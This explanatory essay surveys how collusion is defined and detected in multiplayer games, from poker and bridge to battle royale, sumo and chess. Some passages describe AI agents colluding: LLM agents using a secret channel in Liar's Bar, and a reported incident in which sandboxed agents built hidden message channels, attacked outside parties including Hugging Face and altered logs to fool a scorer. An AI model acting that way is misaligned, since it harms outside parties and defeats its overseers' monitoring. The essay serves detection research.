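# Detecting collusion in games with three or more players

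## What counts as collusion in a game, and what can a detector see?

Collusion in a game occurs when two or more players work together in a way that benefits them, or serves their shared aim, at the expense of other players. These players form the colluding group, and everyone else is an outsider. Poker sites, video-game companies and financial regulators look for colluding groups, and researchers now look for them among AI agents too.

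A simple case is a three-player poker game in which each player holds two private cards. In a betting round, a player may raise (add a fixed sum to the pot), call (match what the others have put in) or fold (give up the hand and the money already staked). Two of the players have agreed that whenever one of them raises, the other will raise after him, whatever cards he holds. Even with a decent hand, the third player now faces two raises instead of one, so she folds more often and the pair takes more of the pots. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) describe this manoeuvre in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*. Each raise is legal, and an honest player could have made it, but the raises in combination harm the third player.

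In game theory, players choose moves (raise, call, fold), and each receives a payoff at the end, here the chips won or lost. Poker is zero-sum among the players, meaning their payoffs add up to zero, so if the two partners are up 10 chips between them, the third player is down 10. It is also a game of private information, because each player knows her own cards but not the others'. Many different deals therefore look the same to her, and game theorists call such a set of indistinguishable situations an information set.

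### Four definitions

Mazrooei and colleagues define collusion as two or more parties "deliberately cooperating to the detriment of the other parties". They distinguish it from cheating, which is using actions or information that the game does not allow. If a player shows his partner his cards, the two are cheating, because the partner gains knowledge from outside his information set. If they only raise behind each other, they collude without cheating. The distinction matters for detection because a breach of the rules may show up in one player's conduct alone, whereas legal collusion can be detected only by comparing the moves of several players.

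Some papers define collusion differently. Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, treat collusion as a complex form of cheating and include the intention to gain an unfair advantage in their definition. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, say that players collude when they cooperate covertly to the disadvantage of others. They have in mind games that forbid players to share information, where colluders have good reason to hide their cooperation.

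In the 2023 workshop paper *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues define collusion by its results and require neither intention nor secrecy. Their setting is the partially observable stochastic game, a very general model of play over time. At each step, every player picks an action based on what they have observed so far, the actions and chance together produce the next state, and each player collects a reward. "Partially observable" means that each player receives only their own incomplete view of the state. Poker fits the model, and so does a market in which firms set prices every day. A player's policy is their complete rule for choosing actions, and a joint policy π lists one policy per player. U_k(π) is the total reward that player k can expect under π, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less.

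A joint policy π′ is then weakly collusive, relative to a baseline π, if there are at least two colluders and, separate from them, at least one victim, such that

- U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j, and
- U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i.

Strong collusion also requires that π and π′ both be Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own policy. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applied the weak version to Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game in which only the next player may challenge a claim. When two language models had a private message channel, their challenge rate fell from 0.976 to 0.307. Their rewards rose compared with a baseline without the channel, and the outsiders' mean reward per game fell from 3.89 to 3.06, so both inequalities held. The paper did not test for strong collusion,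 because language models do not necessarily play equilibria.

Whether players count as colluding depends on the choice of baseline π. Suppose that two of three poker players each take lessons, without telling one another, and improve. Both win more than before and the third player loses more, so they now collude under the weak definition. The strong definition avoids this problem because bad play is not an equilibrium, but hardly anyone can verify an equilibrium in a real game with three or more players, so in practice the baseline has to hold skill fixed.

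Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, make three objections to this definition. It assumes known utilities, but language models may have no coherent ones. It divides players into colluders and victims, although roles can change during a game. It also leaves out communication, without which, they argue, agents are merely coordinating. They define a group of two or more as colluding at a given time if its members have communicated by then and these communications induce all of them to take a harmful action. Communication can pass through intermediaries, and it includes observing what another agent did earlier. A stricter version requires that the agent not take the harmful action when the message is removed. They did not apply this condition, because testing it means rerunning the game without the message, and relied instead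 on a correlation between messages and actions.

The objection about utilities is strong when there is no score, but much weaker in poker, where the payoffs are chips and can be counted without assuming anything about what the players want. As an alternative, Rose and colleagues sort actions into collusive and non-collusive ones, and leave it to an external party, such as the platform's operator, to decide which is which. That is easy when an agent sabotages a code review, but no operator could label a single raise in poker this way.

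### Hard cases

In a board game, two players might openly agree to attack the leader together, so that both gain and the leader loses. This counts as collusion under the payoff definition. Mazrooei and colleagues would also call it collusion, though they add that some settings allow or even encourage it. Bonjour and colleagues would not, because the alliance isn't covert. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a forum post, gives another example, in which an AI system tries to hack a data centre, a monitoring system reports it, and the human staff shut the AI system down. From the hacker's side, the monitor and staff have joined forces at its expense. The payoff definition therefore identifies a pattern of gains and losses, and whether that pattern is objectionable depends on the rules or on whoever runs the game.

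Accidental help is harder to classify. Two weak players may have habits that happen to help each other. Mazrooei and colleagues included such players in their poker experiment, using agents that always play as if the person in the next seat were their partner. These agents do not collude under a definition that requires collusion to be deliberate. Under the payoff definition, the answer depends on whether both gain. On average over all tables, these agents earned less than ordinary players of the same strength, and their habits mostly helped other players.

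*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar case from a tournament in which pairs of computer programs repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Some entries in the single-player league appeared to be feeding points to two of the leading programs. In fact, the leaders' routine for correcting mistakes had triggered exploitable behaviour in those entries, which explained the pattern without any agreement between them. The paper concludes that collusion is essentially undetectable when its trigger is a move that any sensible player might make. This seems right for a detector that has only the moves, but it need not hold for one that also has messages or the programs' code.

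Firms can also keep prices high without talking. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, distinguish explicit collusion, which rests on meetings and agreements, from tacit collusion, in which firms match each other's moves without direct communication. Punishment can sustain tacit collusion if a firm that undercuts the others then faces a period of low prices that costs it more than it gained. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) describes pricing programs that learn to punish undercutting this way by trial and error, and defines collusion as payoffs above the competitive equilibrium, sustained at the expense of a third party. But Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that a broad class of learning programs will not collude in the standard market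 model.

The four definitions disagree about this case. If the sellers are the only players, all of them gain and there is no victim, so the payoff definition does not apply unless the buyers are also players. Rose and colleagues' definition requires communication, but it may still cover the silent firms because it counts watching a rival's past prices as communication. The terms "deliberate" and "covert" help little in deciding whether firms are colluding when the prices are public and the seller is a learning program.

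The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 raises the question of whether collusion has to harm a player in the game. AI agents that OpenAI had confined to isolated test environments built unintended message channels and used them to coordinate attacks on outside parties, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rose and colleagues point out that the collusion left no agent worse off, so a detector that looks for a losing player would have found none. They still count the case as collusion because their definition includes harm to people outside the game. A definition based on secrecy also fits the case badly. According to *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. Some commenters on the post disagree, citing the agents' attempts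 to alter their logs. According to the post, the agents meant those changes to fool an automated scorer.

### What a detector has to work with

No record of play contains an intention. A detector has to infer it, or do without it, from whatever evidence its operator can collect.

The most limited records contain only results, such as who won, how much they won, or each player's final rank. Game companies usually have more data. Greige and colleagues studied a last-team-standing game that has no way for opposing teams to talk to each other. Their detector used final placements, where teams chose to start, how often the same opponents met, and whether players had also been teammates. These data show that certain opponents repeatedly started near each other and had similar final placements, but not what the players agreed on.

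With a full list of moves, a detector can examine the decisions themselves. In card games, it also needs the private cards to tell an ordinary raise from a suspicious one, because a raise with two aces and a raise with nothing look the same in the public record. Players rarely see each other's cards, but the operator of a poker site has all of them. Mazrooei and colleagues assume the operator's position and record who sat where, each action and each card dealt for every hand.

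Messages between players can reveal a plan before it has any effect, but players can talk where nothing is logged, and they may never carry out a plan that is logged. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit method for AI agents, therefore combines a language model that reads the message logs with measures of regret, which compare what the agents' actions earned with what other actions would have earned. With AI agents, a detector can also use the numerical activity inside the model while it decides. Rose and colleagues train small classifiers, called probes, on this activity.

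### What it returns, and how often it is wrong

Detectors also differ in what they report. Mazrooei and colleagues score every pair of players and rank the pairs, so that investigators can start at the top of the list. They compare this to screening in the study of cartels, which flags cases that deserve a closer look but does not prove collusion. Other detectors name a specific group. A detector can also report only that some group in the game is colluding, which Rose and colleagues note is possible without knowing which group it is.

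Suppose a detector scores six pairs of players. The two colluding pairs get 9 and 5, and the four honest pairs get 7, 4, 3 and 1. If the operator flags every score of 5 or more, he catches both colluding pairs but also flags one of the four honest pairs, a false-alarm rate of 25%. If he flags only scores of 8 or more, the false-alarm rate drops to zero, but he misses one colluding pair.

Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive case scores above a randomly chosen honest one. In the example there are 2 × 4 = 8 such comparisons. The collusive pair with a score of 9 outscores all four honest pairs and the one with 5 outscores three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

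A detector with a high AUROC can still flag mostly honest pairs, because colluders are rare. One dataset of Greige and colleagues contains 347,890 pairs of opponents, while the game's designers had confirmed fewer than 100 colluders. If nearly all those pairs are honest, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 3,500 of them. Banned players lose accounts in which they have invested time and often money, so Greige and colleagues would rather miss some colluders than punish an innocent player. They leave every decision to human reviewers.

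The false-alarm rate is also only as accurate as the honest baseline, the model or sample of how people play when nobody colludes. If 20 teams finished in random order, two given teams would land next to each other in the top ten in about 5% of matches. Greige and colleagues calculated a 0.00094 chance of this happening in three matches out of five. But in the same dataset they found 6,771 pairs of opponents that placed in the top ten with an average gap of two ranks or less. Most of these pairs are very unlikely to be colluders. Strong teams often finish near the top together without colluding, which a baseline of random finishes ignores.

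Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each hand independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest table has a 63% chance of at least one within 100 hands. One remedy, described by Rose and colleagues, is to keep a running ratio of how probable the record is under collusion to how probable it is under honest play, and to raise the alarm only when the ratio reaches 100. If the model of honest play is correct, this keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, however long play continues. However, the detector takes longer to confirm real collusion.

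## What changes when a game has three or more players?

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. If two people playing poker against each other agree to change their strategies, and the change earns one of them 10 more chips, the other loses those 10 chips. No joint plan can leave both better off, so they have no reason within the game to collude. One of them can still lose on purpose, but only for a reason outside the game, such as a bribe.

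Two firms that set prices can collude because their profits do not sum to zero. If both charge 12 instead of 10 and keep most of their customers, both earn more, and the extra money comes from the buyers, who are not players in the usual model of a market. Two players can therefore collude only against someone outside the game. If nobody outside the game loses from their joint gain, the players are cooperating in the ordinary sense.

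With a third player, the victim of collusion can be one of the players. If the game is zero-sum, players 1 and 2 can together gain only what player 3 loses. This helps a detector because the same record contains both the gains and the harm. But the pair's total doesn't determine how each colluder does. Player 1 may be up 15 chips and player 2 down 5, in which case player 2 benefits only if they share the winnings afterwards. Players 1 and 2 would also gain whatever player 3 lost by simply playing badly, even if nobody colluded. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs to know how much player 3 should lose against honest opponents, which is much harder to determine with three players than with two.

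### The loss of the equilibrium benchmark

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent the first from exceeding. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that if each player picks a strategy from a different Nash equilibrium, they still form an equilibrium with the same payoffs. As Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy in a game that favours neither side cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

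None of this holds with three players. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many because the whole arrangement can rotate. If each player independently computes an equilibrium and takes a place in it, they will probably not be evenly spaced.

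Equilibria can also differ in who wins. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, studied a tiny poker game with four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Call the players Ann, Ben and Cara, in the order in which they act. Each puts in one chip and receives one card. A player may then bet one more chip, the others call or fold, and the highest card still in play wins. In the equilibria that Szafron and colleagues found, Ann never bets first, and Ben sometimes bluffs with card 1 or card 2. Let β be the larger of his two bluffing probabilities, which can be anything from 0 to 1/4. The average payoffs per hand, in chips, are

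- Ann: −(1/2 + β)/24
- Ben: −1/48
- Cara: (1 + β)/24

If Ben never bluffs, Ann loses 0.021 chips per hand and Cara wins 0.042. If he bluffs as often as the equilibria allow, Ann loses 0.031 and Cara wins 0.052. This bluffing moves one chip from Ann to Cara every 96 hands without changing Ben's own payoff.

Szafron and colleagues also combined strategies from different equilibria in this family. In one combination, Ben's average loss rose from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip per hand, even though each player's strategy belonged to some equilibrium. An investigator who compared his losses with the equilibrium figure might wrongly suspect the other two players of colluding against him.

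In games with three or more players, the investigator may not even have an equilibrium to compare play with. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one, and even approximating one is hard in theory. Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus to beat human players at six-player poker, not to find an equilibrium. It beat elite professionals using a method that is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in such a game. Because even play this strong may depart from equilibrium, a departure is weak evidence of collusion.

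Nor does equilibrium play protect anyone from a colluding pair, because two players who change their strategies together may still gain.

### How much two coordinated players can take

Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. Player 1 picks T or B, player 2 picks L or R, and player 3 picks W or E, all at the same time. Player 3's payoffs are:

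| Players 1 and 2 pick | Player 3 picks W | Player 3 picks E |
|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | −1 | 0 |
| (B, R) | 0 | −1 |
| (T, R) or (B, L) | 0 | 0 |

To make the game zero-sum, suppose that players 1 and 2 split whatever player 3 loses.

First let players 1 and 2 randomise independently. Player 1 picks T with probability p, and player 2 picks L with probability q. Player 3 then loses pq on average if she picks W and (1 − p)(1 − q) if she picks E. If she knows p and q, she picks the option with the smaller loss. When p + q is at most 1, the smaller loss is pq. Since q is at most 1 − p, this loss is at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. When p + q is above 1, the same argument works with the two options swapped. The pair can reach 1/4 by setting p = q = 1/2, so −1/4 is the lowest average payoff they can force on player 3 by playing independently.

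If players 1 and 2 coordinate, they can play (T, L) half the time and (B, R) the other half, without player 3 knowing which is coming. Whether she picks W or E, her payoff is −1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, so it averages −1/2. The pair cannot do better, because the probabilities of (T, L) and (B, R) add up to at most 1, and player 3 can always choose the side where her probability of losing is at most 1/2.

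Coordination doubles her loss, but each partner still picks each option half the time, so neither partner's behaviour looks different on its own. Each move carries 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as a fair coin flip. If the partners move independently, the four combinations of moves are equally likely and the pair carries 2 bits. If they coordinate, only two combinations occur and the pair carries 1 bit. Mutual information is the sum of the separate uncertainties minus the joint uncertainty, so it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits for independent play and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit for coordinated play.

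Much weaker dependence can still seriously harm Player 3. Suppose the partners play (T, L) or (B, R), with equal probability, in three rounds out of four, and neither pair in the fourth. Player 3 then loses 3/8 on average, halfway between 1/4 and 1/2, but the mutual information is only about 0.19 bits.

To coordinate this way, the partners need shared information that player 3 lacks. Bavly and Peretz note that if the partners share only the history of play, and she remembers all of it, she can still hold her loss to 1/4. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, describes how a pair can coordinate without talking during the game. Before play, they write several joint plans, put each in an envelope, and pick one envelope at random. Each partner then carries out his part of the plan inside. They may not even need to communicate before the game, since both could feed the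 time on a common clock into the same random number generator. An operator who reads every message sent during the game would find no evidence of the coordination.

### The team-maxmin equilibrium

The figure of 1/4 is an instance of a more general idea, the team-maxmin equilibrium, which von Stengel and Koller introduced in 1997. A team of players with identical payoffs faces a single adversary. The teammates can agree on their strategies in advance but must randomise independently, and they choose the strategies that give the team the highest payoff against the adversary's best response. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, shows that such an equilibrium exists in a more general class of games. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), the value of a team-maxmin equilibrium is unique, and no Nash equilibrium is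 better for the team.

Other equilibria can be much worse for the team. If player 1 always picks B, player 2 always picks R and player 3 always picks W, nobody wins or loses anything, and no player can gain by switching alone. Players 1 and 2 would profit only if they switched to T and L together. The same game therefore has one equilibrium in which player 3 loses nothing and another in which she loses 1/4 per round, and neither involves coordinated randomising.

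Farina uses a version of this game to show that a team's game may not have a single value. The team can secure only 1/4 if it has to reveal its independent probabilities before the adversary chooses, but it can get at least 1/2 if the adversary has to reveal hers first. For example, if she decides by flipping a fair coin, the team can play (T, L) every time. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value is the same whichever side reveals first.

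Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) showed in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that a team can multiply its team-maxmin payoff by at most m^(n−2) by coordinating its random choices, in a game with n players in total, m actions each and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The limit is 2 for three players with two actions each, which the example reaches, and 100 for four players with ten actions each. They also showed that in some games coordination adds nothing. According to *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017), this is true of games of perfect information, where players move in turn and see everything that has happened, as in many board games. A team in such a game has no use for a secret random plan, so a detector has to look at whom the moves help.

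To use either figure as a benchmark, an operator would have to know which players form the team. The coordinated figure is easier to compute, because a perfectly coordinated team acts like a single player, which turns the game into a two-player one. The team-maxmin figure is hard even to approximate. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* reports that finding even one exact Nash equilibrium of a team game is CLS-complete, which means no fast method is known.

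Real colluders may not fit the model either. Most work on team games assumes that all teammates have the same payoff, as *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) points out, but two colluding poker players who keep their own winnings have different payoffs. When Mazrooei and colleagues built colluding poker agents, they had each agent value its partner's chips 0.9 times as much as its own, because this earned the pair more than any other weight they tried.

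Even with both figures, a large loss would not prove collusion. If player 3 loses 1/2 per round, the others may be coordinating, or player 1 may have settled on T and player 2 on L without any agreement while she picks between W and E by coin flip. In the second case, she could end her losses by always picking E, at least until the others adjusted. The limit of 1/4 applies only if she responds well to what the others do, so an investigator has to examine her play as well as theirs.

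### Innocent play that helps one rival and hurts another

In a two-player zero-sum game, a move that hurts the opponent helps the player who makes it. With three players, a move that hurts one opponent may also help the other, so even honest players constantly help each other.

Attacking the leader is a common case. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara are racing to 10 points, and on each turn a player either scores a point or takes one from a rival. Ann has 9 points and the others have 6 each. It is Ben's turn, then Cara's, then Ann's. If Ben and Cara both score, Ann wins. Ben scores anyway, because he expects Cara to deal with the threat. Cara takes a point from Ann, which stops Ann from winning on her next turn and keeps Ben in the game. Compared with a baseline in which both score, Ben and Cara are better off and Ann is worse off, which satisfies the payoff definition of weak collusion. But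 they agreed on nothing, and Cara would have lost on Ann's next turn if she had done anything else.

A player who honestly attacks the leader also switches targets when the lead changes. If Ben reaches 9 points, Cara should attack him. If she repeatedly lets him win when she could have stopped him, the suspicion of collusion is much stronger, but an investigator can see this only in games where the lead changes hands.

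A truce leaves even less evidence, because it consists of attacks that do not happen. Suppose that if Ann and Ben fought, each would lose 2 points and Cara would gain 4. A truce then benefits both Ann and Ben at Cara's expense, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game it could never benefit both sides. Ann and Ben may each hold back simply because the other does.

Such alliances may be harder to form than these examples suggest. Ben and Cara would each rather leave the attack on Ann to the other. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) calls this kind of conflict a social dilemma, in which each player's private interest works against an alliance that would benefit both. In its experiments, programs that learned independently by trial and error failed to form alliances, but they did better when they could also make contracts with each other. This result lends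 a little support to treating a stable alliance between independent learning programs as suspicious. However, the experiments used simple games, and people or agents that can talk may form alliances without a contract.

A player who can no longer win may still decide who does. If Cara has no chance of catching up and her last move can give the game to either Ann or Ben, her own result is the same either way. She may choose at random, out of spite, or because Ben is her partner. Ben's bluffing in the four-card poker game has the same effect, even though every player can still win. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the same effect in an even smaller poker game, where one player can move profit between the other two without reducing his own once the pot is large enough.

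The payoff definition does not cover this case because it requires every colluder to gain. When Ben bluffs more, Cara gains and Ann loses, but Ben's payoff does not change. If Cara secretly pays him half a chip for every 96 hands, both of them profit at Ann's expense. The cards and bets would look the same if Ben simply liked to bluff.

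## Why are most detectors built for one kind of game?

Designers of detectors usually deal with ambiguous moves like Ben's bluffs by using their knowledge of one game. They pick a favour that honest players of that game rarely do for each other and search the records for it. A favour can be a move that helps another player or a decision not to hurt him. Favours differ so much between games that a detector built for one game can be useless or misleading in another.

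### Bridge

In contract bridge, four players form two partnerships, and each player holds 13 of the 52 cards. The partnerships first bid for a contract, a promise to win a certain number of the 13 tricks (rounds of play). Partners may tell each other about their cards only through bids and plays whose meaning the opponents also know. Partners are supposed to help each other, so helping is not suspicious. They cheat if they swap information about their cards by phone or instant message.

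Yan (2010), in *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, proposes to catch such pairs by checking whether their decisions make sense without knowledge of the partner's cards. For a given bid, or for the opening lead (the first card played), a program lists the actions that the player could justify from her own hand and the earlier bids. It then lists the actions she would choose if she could also see her partner's hand. Her actual action is suspicious if it appears only on the second list.

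Yan gives an example from a real online game. West bid one heart, North doubled, which asked South to name his best suit, and East bid two hearts. South held five diamonds headed by the ace and only three spades, so the list of honest bids contained only three diamonds. South bid two spades. North held six spades, including the ace and king, and two spades was the recommended bid with both hands in view, so the program would flag it. But an honest player who didn't want to go as high as three diamonds might also have bid two spades, so the verdict depends on how complete the list of honest bids is.

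The same idea works for a penalty double, which a player makes to raise the stakes when she expects the opponents' contract to fail. A contract at level n requires 6 + n tricks, so the defenders need 8 − n to defeat it, or four tricks at level four. If a player doubles a level-four contract when her own hand and the bidding justify expecting only two tricks, but her hand and her partner's together justify expecting four, she may know her partner's cards.

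Yan reports no tests of the method and lists several obstacles. A beginner and an expert may honestly play the same hand differently, so the program needs a model of each player's skill. The program also needs the bidding conventions the players use. One suspicious bid may be a lucky guess, a misclick or a brilliant choice, so only a long run of such bids is strong evidence. Cheats who are good players can avoid bids they couldn't explain.

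The method may not work for every form of bridge. Yan suggests starting with duplicate bridge, in which other tables play the same cards and the players compare scores. In rubber bridge, the score carries over from deal to deal, and a pair may sensibly accept a bad result now to prevent a worse one later. Their bidding would look absurd in a program's analysis of that deal alone.

In chess, both players see the whole board, so A_h and A_c would be identical and the test could never flag anything. The test would also miss the two poker players who raise behind each other without showing each other their cards, because the partner's cards don't explain those raises either.

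### Shooter games

In a shooter game where everyone fights everyone, two players who agree not to shoot each other can save their resources for the rest. Players call this soft play. Laasonen and Smed, in *Soft Play Detection in Shooter Games Using Hit Matrix Analysis*, look for it in a table of how often each player hit each of the others. They tested several ways of finding groups whose members rarely hit each other. One of the two best works as follows:

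1. For each player, rank the others by number of hits, fewest first, and keep the top k.
2. Put each player in a group of one.
3. Score each pair by adding up the ranks they give each other. Two players who top each other's lists score 1 + 1 = 2.
4. Merge the two groups with the lowest average score between their members, and repeat until the scores get too high or only a set number of groups remains.

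The tests used computer-controlled players in Pakuhaku, a simple game in which eight players collect pills and can freeze each other with a ray. The player with the most pills at the end wins. Two of the players colluded by never shooting each other. When all players had the same skill and strategy, each colluder won 6.3 more games out of 50 than the average outsider. With mixed skills and strategies, the advantage shrank to 1.7 games out of 50. In both settings, three of the four clustering methods separated the colluding pair from the rest in most games.

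All the methods failed when the colluders sometimes shot each other. This failure is less serious because those colluders won slightly fewer games than the outsiders. However, they kept a better ratio of kills to deaths, which some players care about.

More seriously, Laasonen and Smed left open how to decide whether a game contains colluders at all. They measured how often the methods found a colluding group that was present, but not how often the methods raised false alarms. They also ignored skill, though they note that a bad player may be hard to tell from a colluder. A player with poor aim rarely hits anyone, so he may appear to be colluding with everyone.

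Many shooter games have teams, and teammates have a legitimate reason not to shoot each other, so the detector would need the team lists to avoid flagging them. In poker, it would have nothing to count, because a raise has no single target.

Even within Pakuhaku, one detector did not cover every kind of collusion. In earlier work, Laasonen and Smed looked for other kinds, such as blocking opponents, using decision trees, which classify players through a series of yes-or-no questions.

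### Risk

The board game Risk also consists largely of attacks on particular opponents, but its rules do not forbid coalitions. Players use armies to capture each other's territories, and the last one on the board wins. For *Impact of Collusion and Coalitions in RISK*, Knudsen collected 75 online games, each with four human players and a neutral side that never attacked. He treated two players as a coalition while at most a quarter of their attacks were on each other. In the main analysis, he weighted attacks by how much they changed each opponent's strength, a score that combines armies, territories and bonuses.

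To choose the threshold, he asked expert players to secretly record their alliances, which they did in 14 of the games. The threshold still missed some explicit agreements. Partners sometimes swapped territories so that both could collect bonuses, but a player in Risk takes a territory by attacking it, so the detector counted these swaps as hostility.

It found 767 periods of apparent coalition, 36% of which lasted a single round. Many of these may be coincidences. Suppose that each of the four players picks one opponent at random and attacks only him. The probability that two given players choose the same victim is then 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, which is Knudsen's estimate for one round. But there are six pairs at the table, so under the same assumption at least one pair shares a victim in eight rounds out of nine. Two given players are more likely to leave each other alone than to share a victim,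 with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Real players spread their attacks, which, as Knudsen points out, makes accidental coalitions less likely.

The partners' combined ranking stayed the same in 53% of the periods, improved in 30% and got worse in 17%. The detector therefore mostly finds truces, only some of which clearly helped the pair. Knudsen could accept this because he wanted to study coalitions, not punish anyone. On a poker site, the same rule would produce many false accusations.

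Two players can also look like allies because they are on opposite sides of the map and can't reach each other until their borders meet.

### Battle royale games

Greige and colleagues studied a battle royale, a last-team-standing game in which 20 teams land on a large map and fight. Their work began with complaints from players, some of whom had posted videos of opposing teams staying close together without fighting, attacking others jointly, and taking first and second place.

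The detector uses landing spots, final ranks, shared history and the number of matches in a row in which two opponents have met. The game matches players at random with others of similar skill, so two opponents who keep meeting may have arranged to join at the same time. The two datasets cover 113,060 matches over three days and 44,097 matches over two days.

The designers had confirmed too few colluders to train a classifier on examples, so Greige and colleagues used an Isolation Forest. This algorithm finds unusual cases without being told what collusion looks like:

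1. Take a sample of 1,000 pairs, each described by its features.
2. Choose one feature at random, then a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values in the sample. Split the pairs at the cut-off.
3. Repeat this in each part until every pair is alone. The splits form a tree.
4. Build 100 such trees.
5. Count how many splits it takes to isolate each pair, and average over the trees. The fewer the splits, the more unusual the pair.

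Suppose the only feature is the average distance between two teams' final ranks, and four pairs have values of 1, 5, 5.5 and 6. A random cut-off between 1 and 6 has an 80% chance of falling between 1 and 5, which would isolate the first pair. The pair with a value of 6 has a 10% chance of being isolated after one split. Colluding pairs should be as easy to isolate as the first pair if they are rare and differ from the rest.

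The algorithm flagged 288 pairs in the larger dataset and 56 in the smaller. The game's designers reviewed the 20 most unusual pairs in each. They judged 14 of the 20 in the larger dataset to be probable colluders and confirmed 16 of the 20 in the smaller as colluders. The flagged pairs also included all the colluders in the smaller dataset whom the designers had confirmed beforehand.

These are good results for a list of suspects, but they don't show how many of the remaining flagged pairs were innocent or how many colluders the algorithm missed. The check was also not independent, because the designers said their verdicts depended most on repeated close finishes and the number of consecutive matches, both of which the algorithm had used. The confirmed colluders are better evidence, though there were only a handful.

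An Isolation Forest also flags unusual pairs whether or not their behavior is suspicious. In the smaller dataset, it flagged pairs that finished more than 14 ranks apart on average, which is the opposite of what colluders do. In the larger one, two of the five most unusual pairs had played 18 matches against each other, but their placements were too far apart for the designers to confirm collusion.

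In a small league, the same opponents meet all the time, so frequent meetings would not suggest collusion. The method also depends on colluders being rare. If half the pairs colluded, colluding pairs would no longer be outliers, and the algorithm might flag the most unusual honest players instead.

### Sumo and chess

Some tournaments consist of two-player matches but rank many players at the end, so two opponents can both gain in the tournament even if one of them has to lose the match.

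*Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) studies professional sumo, in which each of 66 wrestlers fights 15 bouts in a tournament. A wrestler with eight wins rises in the ranking, and one with seven falls. On average, the eighth win is worth about 11 places and any other win about three. If a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses goes into his last bout against an opponent who already has eight wins, he can gain about 11 places, while his opponent can lose only about three. Duggan and Levitt value a place at roughly $3,000 a year, so fixing the bout leaves the two wrestlers with a combined gain of about $24,000 a year, at the expense of the wrestlers the winner overtakes.

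"Winning Isn't Everything: Corruption in Sumo Wrestling" uses the results of more than 32,000 bouts from 1989 to 2000. If every bout were a coin flip, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish a 15-bout tournament with seven wins and the same share with eight. Instead, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If fixing explains all of this increase, about half of those bouts were fixed, because a wrestler who wins every fixed bout and half of the others wins 75% overall, 25 points above an even chance.

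Wrestlers who need a win may also simply try harder. Duggan and Levitt tested this in several ways:

- The next time the same two wrestlers met, the one who had needed the win did about 7 percentage points worse than expected. By the meeting after that, the effect had gone. This fits a debt that he repaid by losing on purpose.
- The extra wins disappeared in tournaments held while the media were reporting on match fixing. They also disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize and so had a reason to win.
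- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win did 26 points better than usual. Bouts that involved a clean wrestler showed no significant effect.

Effort does not easily explain this combination, especially the losses at the next meeting. One prediction failed. Frequent meetings should make favours easier to repay, but pairs who had met often in the past year were not more likely to help each other. The evidence also consists of averages over many bouts, so it cannot show that a particular bout was fixed.

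In chess, players can help each other by agreeing to a draw. Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, examined tournaments from 1940 to 1978 in which every player met every other, to see whether Soviet players deliberately drew with each other to save their effort for foreign opponents. The American player Bobby Fischer had complained that the Soviets worked as a team. According to ChessBase's *Famous chess cheating tales*, the organisers later restructured the world championship to prevent a repeat.

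Moul and Nye compared play in international qualifying tournaments with play in Soviet national tournaments, where there were no foreign players to collude against. The results were consistent with an arrangement among the Soviets to draw, not with honest competition among them. Washington University's *Cheating in world chess championships is nothing new, study suggests* reports Moul and Nye's finding that, from 1940 to 1964, the Soviets did noticeably better in critical tournaments than their ratings and past results predicted.

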